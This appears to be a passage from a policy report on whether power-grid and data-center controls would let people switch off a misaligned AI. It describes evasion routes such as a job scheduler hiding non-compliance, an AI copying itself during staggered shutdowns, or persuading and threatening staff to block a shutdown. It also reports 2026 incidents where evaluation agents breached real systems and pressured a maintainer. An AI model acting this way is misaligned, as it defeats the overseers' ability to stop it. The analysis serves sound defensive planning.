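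The grid spent 4 minutes and 23 seconds of the allowed nine minutes below the limit. The four orders totaled 10,500 MW, about 15 percent of the evening's peak demand. The recovery after 1:55 suggests that the utilities opened many of their breakers within about two minutes. They had lists of circuits ready and could operate the breakers remotely.

ERCOT's orders to cut power peaked at 20,000 MW and continued for 70.5 hours, according to S&P Global (2021). *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations*, from the federal energy regulator FERC, calls this the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and people died. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) gives a higher figure, 23,418 MW, for an event that extended beyond Texas.

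The utilities had to choose quickly whom to disconnect, and they didn't always know what depended on a circuit. San Antonio's utility spared any circuit that served a hospital or police station, its chief executive told the electrical workers' union IBEW. But utilities in Texas cut power to compressor stations on gas pipelines, which reduced the fuel supply to power plants. Someone who disconnects a data center to stop an AI system could make the same kind of mistake if, for example, a hospital's records system runs in the same building.

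### The Texas law of 2025

Utilities usually shed load by switching off local circuits that serve neighborhoods and businesses. A large data center often connects directly to the high-voltage transmission grid, so switching off those circuits doesn't affect it. In 2025 the Texas Legislature passed Senate Bill 6, which deals with this gap and several others. The law's requirements don't all apply to the same customers, though people often describe it as a law for sites of 75 MW or more.

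| Requirement | Which customers | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| The utility must be able to curtail the site during load shedding | Those at transmission voltage that connect after December 31, 2025, whatever their size | None specified |
| The site must run its backup generators or reduce its load when ERCOT directs | New or expanded sites above 75 MW whose backup can serve at least half their demand | "Reasonable notice" that an order may come |
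| The site reduces its load for payment | Volunteers of at least 75 MW | At least 24 hours |

The first requirement is the most useful for cutting off a data center. Each utility has to agree on a procedure and install any necessary equipment before the customer connects. The utility is supposed to coordinate with the customer "to the extent feasible," but the law doesn't require the customer's consent. The law exempts certain critical industrial customers and gas facilities, which is sensible after what happened to the compressor stations.

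The second requirement helps the grid but wouldn't stop an AI system, because a site can comply by switching to its own generators and keep every server running.

Data centers that share a connection with an existing power plant face a stricter rule. When the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved the planned 260 MW site in Armstrong County in July 2026, it required the site to disconnect fully from the grid within 30 minutes of an ERCOT instruction. Crusoe, one of the companies behind the project, objected that such a fast shutdown could damage servers and lose data. According to White & Case, the commission answered that the companies had accepted this risk in exchange for a faster connection. Thirty minutes would have been far too long at 1:55 a.m. in 2021, when only a breaker could have cut power in time.

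Texas has now put much of the law into rules. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission adopted its connection standards for large customers on September 18, 2026, after dropping a non-refundable fee and extending some deadlines. New connections were still paused at that point, because Governor Greg Abbott had halted them in August for an audit of every data center waiting to join the grid. *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (High Plains Public Radio, 2026) reported in November that ERCOT would present the audit's findings on December 10. By then Abbott had lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws. There seems to be no public count of the sites where utilities have installed the curtailment equipment, which data centers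 that connected before 2026 aren't required to have.

### Flexible data centers

A flexible data center lowers its consumption when the grid is short of power. Its software can pause jobs that aren't urgent, slow the chips down or move work to another region. Training an AI model suits this well, because the job can save its progress and resume later. Chatbot requests are harder to delay because users are waiting for the answers.

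In a field test in Phoenix in 2025, software from the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25 percent for three hours during peak demand. Emerald AI reported that the important jobs kept their promised performance. The reduction was probably under a tenth of a megawatt. At a 100-megawatt site, a 25 percent cut would free 25 megawatts and leave 75 megawatts of computing running.

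In August 2025, Google announced agreements with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce machine learning work when their grids are under strain. It had already tried this with the public utility in Omaha during three grid events the year before. The announcement didn't give the size or duration of the reductions, so it doesn't show how much relief the utilities can count on.

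ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is creating a connection path for large customers who agree to let it curtail their power use, Utility Dive reports. In February 2026, ERCOT stakeholders approved a way to register such loads, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT TAC Approves Tabled Curtailable Load NPRR* (2026).

These arrangements depend on the data center's cooperation, because its staff or software must reduce the load when the system operator sends a request or an instruction. If they don't, the utility can see this on its meter and open a breaker, but the meter measures only the total load. A misaligned AI that could influence the job-scheduling software could pause everyone else's work and keep its own job running. If the site still delivered the full 25 percent reduction, the utility would see only that it had complied. No published account describes such a case. Opening a breaker cuts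 power to every job that has no other source, so the software can't choose which of those jobs keep running.

### When data centers disconnect themselves

On July 10, 2024, a device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed in Virginia. Relays correctly cut off the fault, but automatic reclosing repeatedly reconnected the line to restore service. The line faulted six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. Local voltage dropped to between 25 and 40 percent of normal during each fault.

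About 1,500 MW of data centers left the grid. NERC found that their own protection systems, not utility equipment, had disconnected them by moving them to backup power. Much of this protection counted voltage dips. At many sites, three dips within a minute typically switch the computers to backup power, where they stay until someone reconnects them to the grid by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW then left the grid and stayed off it for hours.

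Cutting power at the substation may not stop an AI system. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, describes how a data center can drop off the grid and keep computing without losing a transaction, even in an event involving 3 GW of load.

Demand suddenly fell below supply, the reverse of what happened in Texas in 2021, so the frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage also rose, because the lines were carrying much less power and so lost less voltage along their length. Operators had to switch off capacitor banks, which normally help keep the voltage up. Neither change was dangerous that evening, but high voltage can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect.

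On July 22, 2026, a line failure in Northern Virginia sent 2,970 MW of data centers to backup power. The voltage rose, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect, according to PJM, the system operator for Virginia and much of the Midwest and East Coast. Total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. PJM reduced the output of power plants and had its balance of supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes that NERC's standards allow.

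PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, so a large, well-run grid can withstand an unexpected loss of demand of this size. But the second wave is worrying, because each site that disconnects can raise the voltage at those still connected. The same loss would raise the frequency more on a smaller grid such as Texas's, which has fewer spinning machines to absorb it.

Regulators are requiring data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances. Texas approved such rules in July 2026 (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). FERC also ordered NERC to write national standards. The first set is due by the end of the year, but PJM doesn't expect the part on riding through disturbances until 2027. These rules cover the data centers' own protection systems and don't stop a utility from opening a breaker.

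### Disconnecting one company everywhere

If a government decided to stop one company's AI at every site, and the company could not or would not shut it down, officials would first have to find the computers. PJM started a registry of large customers in October 2026, but it records electricity use at each site, and the customer on the bill may not be the company whose AI runs there. In Armstrong County, Crusoe applied for the connection, then transferred the project to a separate company, Ensign Infrastructure, and the two planned to develop the site with Google. AI companies also rent computers in buildings shared with other customers, so investigators would need cloud providers' records as well as utilities' records.

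The government would also need the legal power to give the order. The Texas rules apply to emergencies on the grid. In PJM's region, Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that federal regulators rejected a plan to let PJM have large new customers cut off first in a shortage, and left that choice to the states. CBS News' *Pennsylvania Utility Commission one step closer to increasing consumer protections* reports that Pennsylvania has proposed making new data centers that haven't secured enough electricity among the first to be cut off, with a final decision expected in January. All these rules and plans were written for a shortage of electricity, and none mentions an AI system that people need to stop while the grid is healthy.

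Timing would be a problem even with a complete list and a valid order. If PJM's region had eight sites of 500 MW each, opening all their breakers together would remove 4,000 MW of load, slightly more than the grid lost in July 2026. Disconnecting one site every two minutes would be gentler on the grid, but the last site would lose grid power 14 minutes after the first. An AI that noticed the first disconnections might use those minutes to copy itself elsewhere, if it had the access.

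Where the generators can carry a whole site, staff could avoid most of that conflict by moving the sites to backup power one at a time while PJM lowered the output of its plants to match. The computers would keep running, and the change might not look unusual because sites often test their generators. Once every site was on backup, staff would stop all the generators and disconnect the batteries at the same moment, which would not affect the grid any further.

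That plan needs a trained and willing crew at all eight sites. Without those crews, the utilities could still open the breakers, but the generators would keep running until their fuel was gone, and the police might have to turn back fuel deliveries.

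## Whether operators can still take over by hand

To stop eight data centers at the same moment, eight crews have to know which engines to shut down and which breakers to open. Every override depends on people in this way. Google's cooling controller gives way to an operator's command, and system operators have the legal authority to order customers disconnected, but neither fact helps if:

1. nobody notices that anything is wrong
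2. staff notice a warning sign but believe the software instead
3. staff no longer know how to do the job without the software
4. too few people can reach the equipment in time

Real grid failures provide good evidence about unnoticed problems and crews. The evidence about misplaced trust and lost skills is weaker, and most of it comes from experiments with pilots and students.

### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

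On August 14, 2003, a blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada left 50 million people without power. It began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose operators relied on alarms from their energy management system to learn when a breaker opened or a line exceeded its limit. That afternoon the alarm program stalled while processing an event. New data queued behind it, and the operators got no warning that the alarms had stopped.

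The table follows the account in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:14 | The last alarm reaches the control room |
| 2:41 | The server running the alarm program fails, and a backup takes over the stalled program along with everything else |
| 2:54 | The backup fails too; both failures page the IT staff, who don't tell the operators |
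| 3:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and trips |
| 3:08 | IT staff restart the main server, see that every program is running and assume the problem is over, but the alarms are still frozen |
| 3:32 | A second line touches a tree and trips |
| 3:41 | A third line does the same |
| 3:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that the alarms aren't working |

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) reports that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect a problem with the alarms. There were other clues. Screens took as long as 59 seconds to refresh, instead of the normal one to three. Several paper charts showed a flat trace because their pens kept drawing the last valid reading, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. The three power lines were carrying only 44, 88 and 93 percent of their emergency ratings when they tripped, so an operator watching for overloads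 would have had little warning.

People outside the control room could see more. American Electric Power, a neighboring utility, called FirstEnergy three times about a line the two companies shared. FirstEnergy's operator dismissed an early report because his own screen showed nothing wrong. MISO, which oversaw the wider area, received signals that breakers had opened, but its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the signals.

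FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to disconnect customers. Investigators later estimated that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 p.m. could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators instead "took no action," according to the task force findings quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

Even after the operators knew the alarms had failed, they decided against the full restart that would have fixed them. The grid was in a precarious state, and they would have had even fewer working tools until the restart finished. Control rooms that rely on an AI assistant could face the same choice if the assistant malfunctions during an emergency, which is the worst time to switch it off.

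None of the software involved was AI. The case shows that operators can assume nothing is wrong when they get no alarms, so an alarm-sorting tool that hid an important alarm could mislead them in the same way. But it doesn't show that AI would make such failures more common, and a tool that matched MISO's breaker signals to the right lines might have exposed the problem an hour earlier.

NERC's standards now require a separate monitor that warns operators when the alarm processor fails. That monitor would catch a stalled program, but not necessarily one that runs normally and filters out something important. FirstEnergy's IT staff were similarly misled when they saw every program running and concluded that the alarms worked. A better check is to send a known test event through the whole system and see whether an alarm appears on the operator's screen.

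### Believing the screen

FirstEnergy's operator trusted his screen over a colleague at a neighboring utility. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured this kind of automation bias in a 1999 experiment with students in a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, most students followed the aid.

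Students have less training than grid operators and much less at stake, so the effect may differ in size for operators. Testing operators with a grid tool is the obvious way to find out. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test, designed at PNNL. A neural network recommended how to prepare for the sudden loss of a piece of equipment, such as a line. The researchers measured how long the operator took, how many changes they made to the grid, and how far the equipment was outside its limits. They used questionnaires to measure trust and workload, and a chest harness to record small variations in the time between heartbeats, which decrease when mental workload rises.

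The published trial shows that researchers can measure how much operators rely on AI advice. Because it had one participant, it can't show how often operators accept bad advice.

Control room culture offers some protection, as Cassiadoro and colleagues describe operations staff as traditionally hesitant to accept new tools. That hesitation may fade with experience, because research reviewed by Wenskovitch and colleagues shows that familiarity and reliability both increase trust. If an assistant makes one mistake in 1,000 recommendations, an operator who sees 20 recommendations a shift and works four shifts a week will encounter a mistake about once every 12 weeks. Staying alert for something that rare is hard, and it gets harder as the assistant improves.

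### Skills that nobody practices

Pilots have worked with reliable automation for decades, which makes them the best-studied case of skill loss. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still fly the aircraft by hand, even those who said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognizing a failed instrument.

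If grid operators are similar, they will remember how to open a breaker but are more likely to have trouble knowing which one to open when the software that estimates the state of the grid is down. That is a reason to practice whole emergencies and not only individual commands.

Part of the problem is older than AI. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that some emergency tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career, yet must remain able to. Machine learning could also reduce operators' practice at everyday tasks. Engineers who relieve overloaded lines by running their own simulations regularly practice working out how the grid will respond, and they would do this less if they mostly approved a program's suggestions.

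No study seems to have tested the same grid operators before and after they began using AI, so it is unknown how quickly AI use would affect their skills.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

At about 3:30 p.m. on December 23, 2015, circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine began opening without any command from the operators. About 225,000 customers lost power.

SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) describes how the attackers emailed office employees Word and Excel files containing malware, stole passwords and used them to enter the network that controlled the grid. They may have spent six months or more there learning how it worked. On the day of the attack, they opened the breakers through the companies' own control software, as an operator would. They also disabled devices that linked substations to the control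 rooms, erased computers and flooded one company's call center with thousands of calls so that customers couldn't report outages.

The operators lost remote control of more than 50 substations and could not regain it. Staff drove to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual, and closed the breakers by hand. According to SANS, an American cybersecurity training organization, all customers had power again within three to six hours.

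Restoration time depends on the number of crews. If driving to a substation and switching it takes 45 minutes, one crew could restore four substations in three hours. Restoring 50 substations would take 13 crews to finish in three hours, or 7 to finish in six. Two crews would need almost 19 hours.

SANS warned that utilities with more automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand. The three companies did have enough automation for an intruder to cause a blackout by opening breakers remotely at many substations, which SANS and E-ISAC suggest made them attractive targets. They also had enough staff who could work without that automation to restore power.

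People carried out this attack, and there is no evidence that they used AI. An AI system with the same passwords could send the same commands, and switching a substation to manual control would block them too. The case is therefore evidence that people can take back a grid from an intruder who controls the software.

It was a small test, though. The companies lost a little over 130 MW, about as much as one large data center uses, and SANS and E-ISAC rate the overall effect on Ukraine's power system as low. The companies restored the supply, but two months later they were still running their networks with restrictions. Crews can run a few dozen substations by hand for a while, but a large utility has hundreds, and someone has to watch each one or visit it whenever conditions change.

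### Restarting a grid from a total blackout

In Ukraine, the wider grid was still running, so closing a breaker restored power. At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost their entire grid after voltage rose and generators disconnected one after another.

Restarting a dead grid is difficult because most power plants need electricity to start. Their pumps, fans and controls won't run without it. A few plants can start on their own, which engineers call a black start. Many are hydroelectric, since a small battery or diesel engine can supply enough power to open the gates and let the water turn the turbine. The usual procedure then has five steps:

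1. Dispatchers open breakers to divide the dead grid into sections, so that a plant doesn't have to supply a whole city as soon as it starts.
2. A black-start plant begins to generate, or a neighboring country sends power over a border line.
3. Dispatchers energize a route to the next power plant, one line at a time. A long line with no customers on it can push the voltage too high, so they can't energize everything at once.
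4. Utilities reconnect customers in small blocks while the plants increase their output to match.
5. Once two restored areas have the same frequency and their voltages are in step, operators close a breaker to join them.

The blocks have to be small because a newly restored area has few spinning machines. By the formula from the load-shedding example, with 50 Hz in place of 60 and H at 4 seconds, connecting a 40 MW block to an area serving 400 MW makes frequency initially fall by about 0.6 Hz a second. On a complete grid serving 25,000 MW, the same block makes it fall by 0.01 Hz a second. Customers also draw more than usual after a long outage, because refrigerators and heaters that normally run at different times all switch on together.

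ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, published a timeline of the Iberian restoration, all in Spanish time.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | A first line from France brings power across the border |
| 13:04 | The link to Morocco is working again |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants begin black starts |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants succeed, after earlier attempts failed |
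| 18:36 | A first line reconnects Spain and Portugal |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |

People chose the order of these steps and coordinated them with power plants, distribution companies and neighboring countries. Here, working "by hand" mostly meant sending switching commands from a control room, not having a technician at every breaker. Governors, relays and other automatic equipment did the faster work. AI seems to have had no part in the restoration.

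Spain's operators rebuilt a national grid in under 16 hours, which is good evidence that they keep the skill even though they almost never use it. But they had working control software and neighboring grids that could supply power. The Ukrainian crews had neither remote control nor, at first, reliable computers, but they could reconnect to a live grid. Restoring power without working control systems or a live grid would be much harder. Control rooms and substations run on batteries and generators during a blackout, and substation batteries typically last for hours. If restoration takes longer than that, remote switching fails too, and technicians have to go to the sites.

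### What New York's regulators have asked

Regulators have begun to worry about dependence on AI, but no one has measured it yet. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) covers an order that New York's Public Service Commission issued on September 17. The order opened an inquiry and contains the commission's concerns and its questions to utilities. It makes no findings about how dependent utilities have become, although the headline is easy to misread as reporting one.

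According to Utility Dive, the commission described AI systems as prone to invented answers, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness." Most of the uses it already knew about have little to do with switching. Con Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and early signs of equipment trouble. The New York Power Authority uses it to analyze drone data on trees near its lines, which is worth doing given what happened in Ohio.

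Utilities must report twice a year, and WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) says the commission will use the reports to decide what rules it needs. The first reports were due in mid-November 2026, under a 60-day deadline, and the commission doesn't appear to have published any conclusions from them. Successive reports will at least show whether AI use is spreading from inspections to control rooms.

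In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's regulator for a similar review. It would cover how much human oversight each AI system has, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

To find out whether staff could manage without the AI, regulators would need more than an inventory of software. They would have to ask when a utility's staff last did each job with the AI switched off, how long it took and what mistakes they made, and neither state has announced that it will ask this.

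### Training, drills and fallback controls

Grid operators already train for failures. NERC requires system operators to list the tasks that affect reliability and check that their staff can perform each one. Control-room staff must also have restoration training every year. Field crews with special switching tasks in a restoration must have at least two hours of training every two years, which is very little for people who might have to run substations without remote control.

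Training can reduce excessive trust in automation, at least in a laboratory. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested 24 people on a simulated process-control system with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software make mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could be wrong, but they still didn't check everything they should have. Control-room staff could get the same experience from practice outage requests with planted mistakes.

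It is not known whether such practice improves operators' performance in a real emergency. Utilities record who attended training and who passed, but there seems to be no public comparison between control rooms that practice without their software and those that don't. The recoveries in Ukraine and Spain show that trained people can do the work, but not how much drills contributed compared with the experience of the people on shift.

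Fallback controllers are easier to test than human operators because they are machines. BCOOLER and the old rules ran on alternate days, so engineers would have discovered within a day if the old rules had stopped working. A fallback that sits unused for two years might fail because someone has replaced a pump or changed a limit in the meantime.

When FirstEnergy's servers failed in 2003, the utility also lost the software that adjusted its power plants. It used a separate backup controller for nine minutes, with no apparent harm. But the backup server for the alarms took over the same stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. A fallback for an AI controller therefore shouldn't share the controller's software or, where possible, its sensors.

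Automation may also make operators better at taking over, because it leaves them more attention for unusual events. Cassiadoro and colleagues consider repetitive work a good candidate for at least partial automation because it is boring and boredom leads to mistakes. But Wenskovitch and colleagues cite research that found automation errors have the worst consequences in the most automated systems. Both can be true, since software that makes routine work easier can also leave operators less prepared to take over when it fails.

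Whether staff can still do the work by hand then depends largely on how managers use the time saved. With the outage-request assistant described earlier, review work fell from 33 hours a day to about three. If staff spent even one of the roughly 30 hours saved each day reviewing requests without the assistant, they would keep using the old skill, and the results would show each week whether they still had it.

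## Does AI in these roles weaken human control over power?

For AI in grids and data centers to put an AI system beyond the reach of its off switch, four things would have to be true:

1. AI gains authority over the equipment that supplies computers with power.
2. People lose the practical ability to override it.
3. The AI in that role is misaligned, or a misaligned system takes control of it.
4. All this happens before people know they need to cut the power.

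A list of four conditions can make the risk look smaller than it is, because one development could satisfy several of them. A capable misaligned agent, for example, might seize the equipment, lock people out and hide what it was doing. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference this makes. If each condition had a one-in-four chance and none affected the others, all four would come true once in 256 cases. If the first had a one-in-four chance, and each of the others had a three-in-four chance once the earlier ones had happened, all four would come true in about one case in ten. The conditions therefore need testing both separately and together.

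### Who controls the supply today

No published case shows machine-learning software controlling a data center's power supply. Machine-learning cooling controllers don't operate the breakers, and Chattanooga's automatic switches follow preset rules. The nearest exception is the small neural network that helps determine whether a relay recloses a breaker.

That could change, because companies tend to give software more authority once it works, as Google did with its cooling program. RAND expects energy companies to come under heavy pressure to cut costs with AI.

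AI could also gain control that nobody meant to give it. Joint government guidance on AI in operational technology warns that AI projects can add connections between office computers, the cloud and industrial equipment, according to Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*. For example, a forecasting program with no authority over breakers may run on a server connected to the network that controls them.

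To keep its own power on, an AI system would only have to stop people from opening a few breakers, which is a much smaller task than running a grid. So it is not very reassuring that no utility would hand a whole grid to AI.

### Breakers, crews, spare parts and owners

One reason to think people will keep control is that they can work on the equipment directly. A technician can trip a breaker by hand and lock it open, and no software can remove the lock. Data centers also need people to keep them running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate worldwide without human consent: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power. Robots and factories are on the list because machines wear out, and for now people make and install most of the replacements.

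Refusing to make repairs would be a slow way to shut down a site, though. If 5 percent of its servers failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still be running after 13 years. Equipment that many servers share gives people more control. A site with no grid power, diesel deliveries or power plant of its own stops within days, and the failure of one large transformer can shut down part of it immediately. But none of this would help much in an emergency that unfolds over hours.

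Separate ownership also protects people, because an intruder who takes over one utility's control room can operate only that utility's breakers. But it makes a complete shutdown of an AI system harder when copies run at sites with different owners, because one owner's delay is enough to keep the system running. Suppose there are copies at eight sites with eight owners, and each owner has a 90 percent chance of cutting the power promptly. If their decisions are independent, all eight do so only 43 percent of the time.

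People could also lose the ability to override AI that has no misaligned aims of its own, a possibility the four-part argument misses. In what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", organizations come to depend on AI over several years, while skills fade and oversight weakens until nobody can take back control. The research on skill loss, most of it on pilots, makes this plausible for grid operators but doesn't show how fast it might happen.

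### Narrow controllers and general agents

"Misaligned" means something different for a program that chooses pump speeds than for one that can read email and write code. The table compares BCOOLER, the cooling controller from the Trane trials, with a hypothetical general agent that a company has connected to its systems.

| | BCOOLER | General agent with passwords and network access |
|---|---|---|
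| What it receives | 50 plant measurements | Text, files and data from any connected system |
| What it can send | 12 settings, within limits | Any command its accounts and tools allow |
| How far ahead it looks | 15 minutes | Potentially hours or days |
| What it could learn about a planned shutdown | Nothing | The order itself, if it can read the messages |
| Whether it could copy itself | No | Possibly, if it can reach its own files and another computer |

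BCOOLER could do harm if its engineers left out a limit. But its inputs contain nothing about people, breakers or its own future, so it cannot plan to stay switched on.

A more capable system could break into a narrow controller and use it as a tool. The danger would then come from the intruder, but the controller's limits would still restrict what it could do. If the local equipment accepts only 12 settings within fixed ranges, the intruder can change only those settings within those ranges, unless it also breaks into the local equipment.

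Misalignment is harder to rule out with general agents. Gruetzemacher cites experiments in which language models schemed, pretended to share their developers' aims or resisted shutdown. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), points to similar warning signs and adds that models may behave differently in tests than in real use. Tests could therefore overstate or understate how likely a model is to misbehave once deployed.

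The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, says that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control are improving. Having these capabilities doesn't mean a model intends to use them, and none of this evidence shows a deployed agent trying to protect its own power supply. But the evidence does show that a utility can't assume a general agent is safe just because a cooling controller was.

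### Tests on simulated industrial controls

AISI uses a simulation called Cooling Tower to test whether AI models can attack industrial equipment. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed to complete it, and no other model had completed it, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On May 13, AISI reportedly announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in about 3 of 10 attempts.

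That figure comes from Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, which treats it as provisional. The sample is also small, and 3 successes in 10 attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent.

Models did better on AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company's office network. GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos reportedly in 6 of 10. Office networks matter to grid security because the attackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 began by breaking into office computers.

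Success in a simulation doesn't show that a model would try this without instructions, or that it could do the same to a working utility, whose equipment may be unusual and whose staff may be watching. But a model first succeeded on industrial controls within weeks of a report that none could. AISI says the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. Developers have released stronger models since May, so the result probably understates what the best ones can do now.

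### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

Several organizations disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had gone beyond their tests and acted on real computer systems.

- In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.
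- On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency.
- On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its own research systems, Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* reports. Agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to pressure its maintainer into approving it, as Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, describes.

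A private cybersecurity tester reported a similar problem in August, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*.

None of these incidents is known to have involved power equipment. The agents were also being tested on their hacking ability, and AISI had given its agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. METR judged that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them, so that incident is poor evidence that AI resists being switched off.

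It is better evidence that agents can reach systems nobody authorized them to use. All three organizations in the list specialize in AI, and they still misjudged what their agents could reach. A utility with a small computer security team may find it harder to know what an agent on its network can do.

### Whether people would know in time

The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

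The known cases of agents misbehaving left traces, but nobody can count the cases that left none. Even a week is far too long if the agent can copy itself to other computers in the meantime. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

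Frequent small accidents could make it easier or harder for staff to recognize a serious one. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) extends Charles Perrow's work on high-risk technologies, arguing that damaging AI accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Staff who deal with an AI failure every month will get practice, but they may also mistake a serious failure for another routine fault.

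*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran to find out how officials would react to a cyberattack by AI agents. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They learned only in the second half that AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

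Before that, their advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They didn't think the United States could do both. They agreed that some steps made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centers that might be compromised. Officials can therefore act on a suspect site before they know who or what is behind the attack, as long as they have been told which site it is.

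Participants in the exercise doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They wanted a list of what to unplug first, and some wanted shutdown switches physically built into the equipment. An exercise can't show what officials would do in a real crisis. The participants were also eventually told that AI was to blame, which might be the hardest thing to establish in reality.

### Whether they would agree to cut the power

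People who recognize the danger might still refuse to act. The same data center may run an AI system, a hospital's records and a bank's payments, and the person at the breaker can be sure of the harm from a shutdown but not of the harm from waiting. A rough rule shows what they have to weigh. Cutting the power is worth it if

p × s × L > C

If cutting a data center's power would do a tenth as much harm as a dangerous AI running there, and has a 50 percent chance of stopping that AI, then the shutdown prevents more expected harm than it causes only when the probability that the AI is dangerous exceeds 20 percent. If a hospital and a bank that use the data center can move to another site, and that halves the harm from the shutdown, the threshold falls to 10 percent. A second site for hospital records therefore makes it easier to switch AI off, even though it seems to have nothing to do with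 AI.

People may disagree about each of those quantities, and an AI system that could talk to them might exploit the disagreement. It could produce evidence that it is harmless, exaggerate the harm a shutdown would cause, or persuade one person that a colleague has made a mistake. It might also use threats. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical AI that kills 1 percent of the world's population to frighten the rest into submission. The post presents this as a simplified threat to plan for, but such a threat would work even if every breaker had a manual release.

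Gruetzemacher proposes that large power plants and grids keep a physical shutdown that software alone can't bypass, and that two people prove their identity in person before a restart. It makes sense to require two people only for the restart. Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of talking any one person into the wrong decision, and that people decide independently. It would persuade both people to restart too early only 4 percent of the time. If a shutdown also required two people, the AI could block it by persuading either one, and would succeed 36 percent of the time.

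The drawback is that one mistaken or malicious employee could then stop the equipment. That risk may be acceptable for a data center with a backup elsewhere, but it is much harder to accept for a power plant that serves a city in winter.

### Cutting power as an emergency response

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three extreme responses: nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools that hunt or crowd out the rogue system. The paper assumes that the AI is, or soon will be, spread around the world and that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. It considers only responses that the United States could carry out quickly and alone, with global reach.

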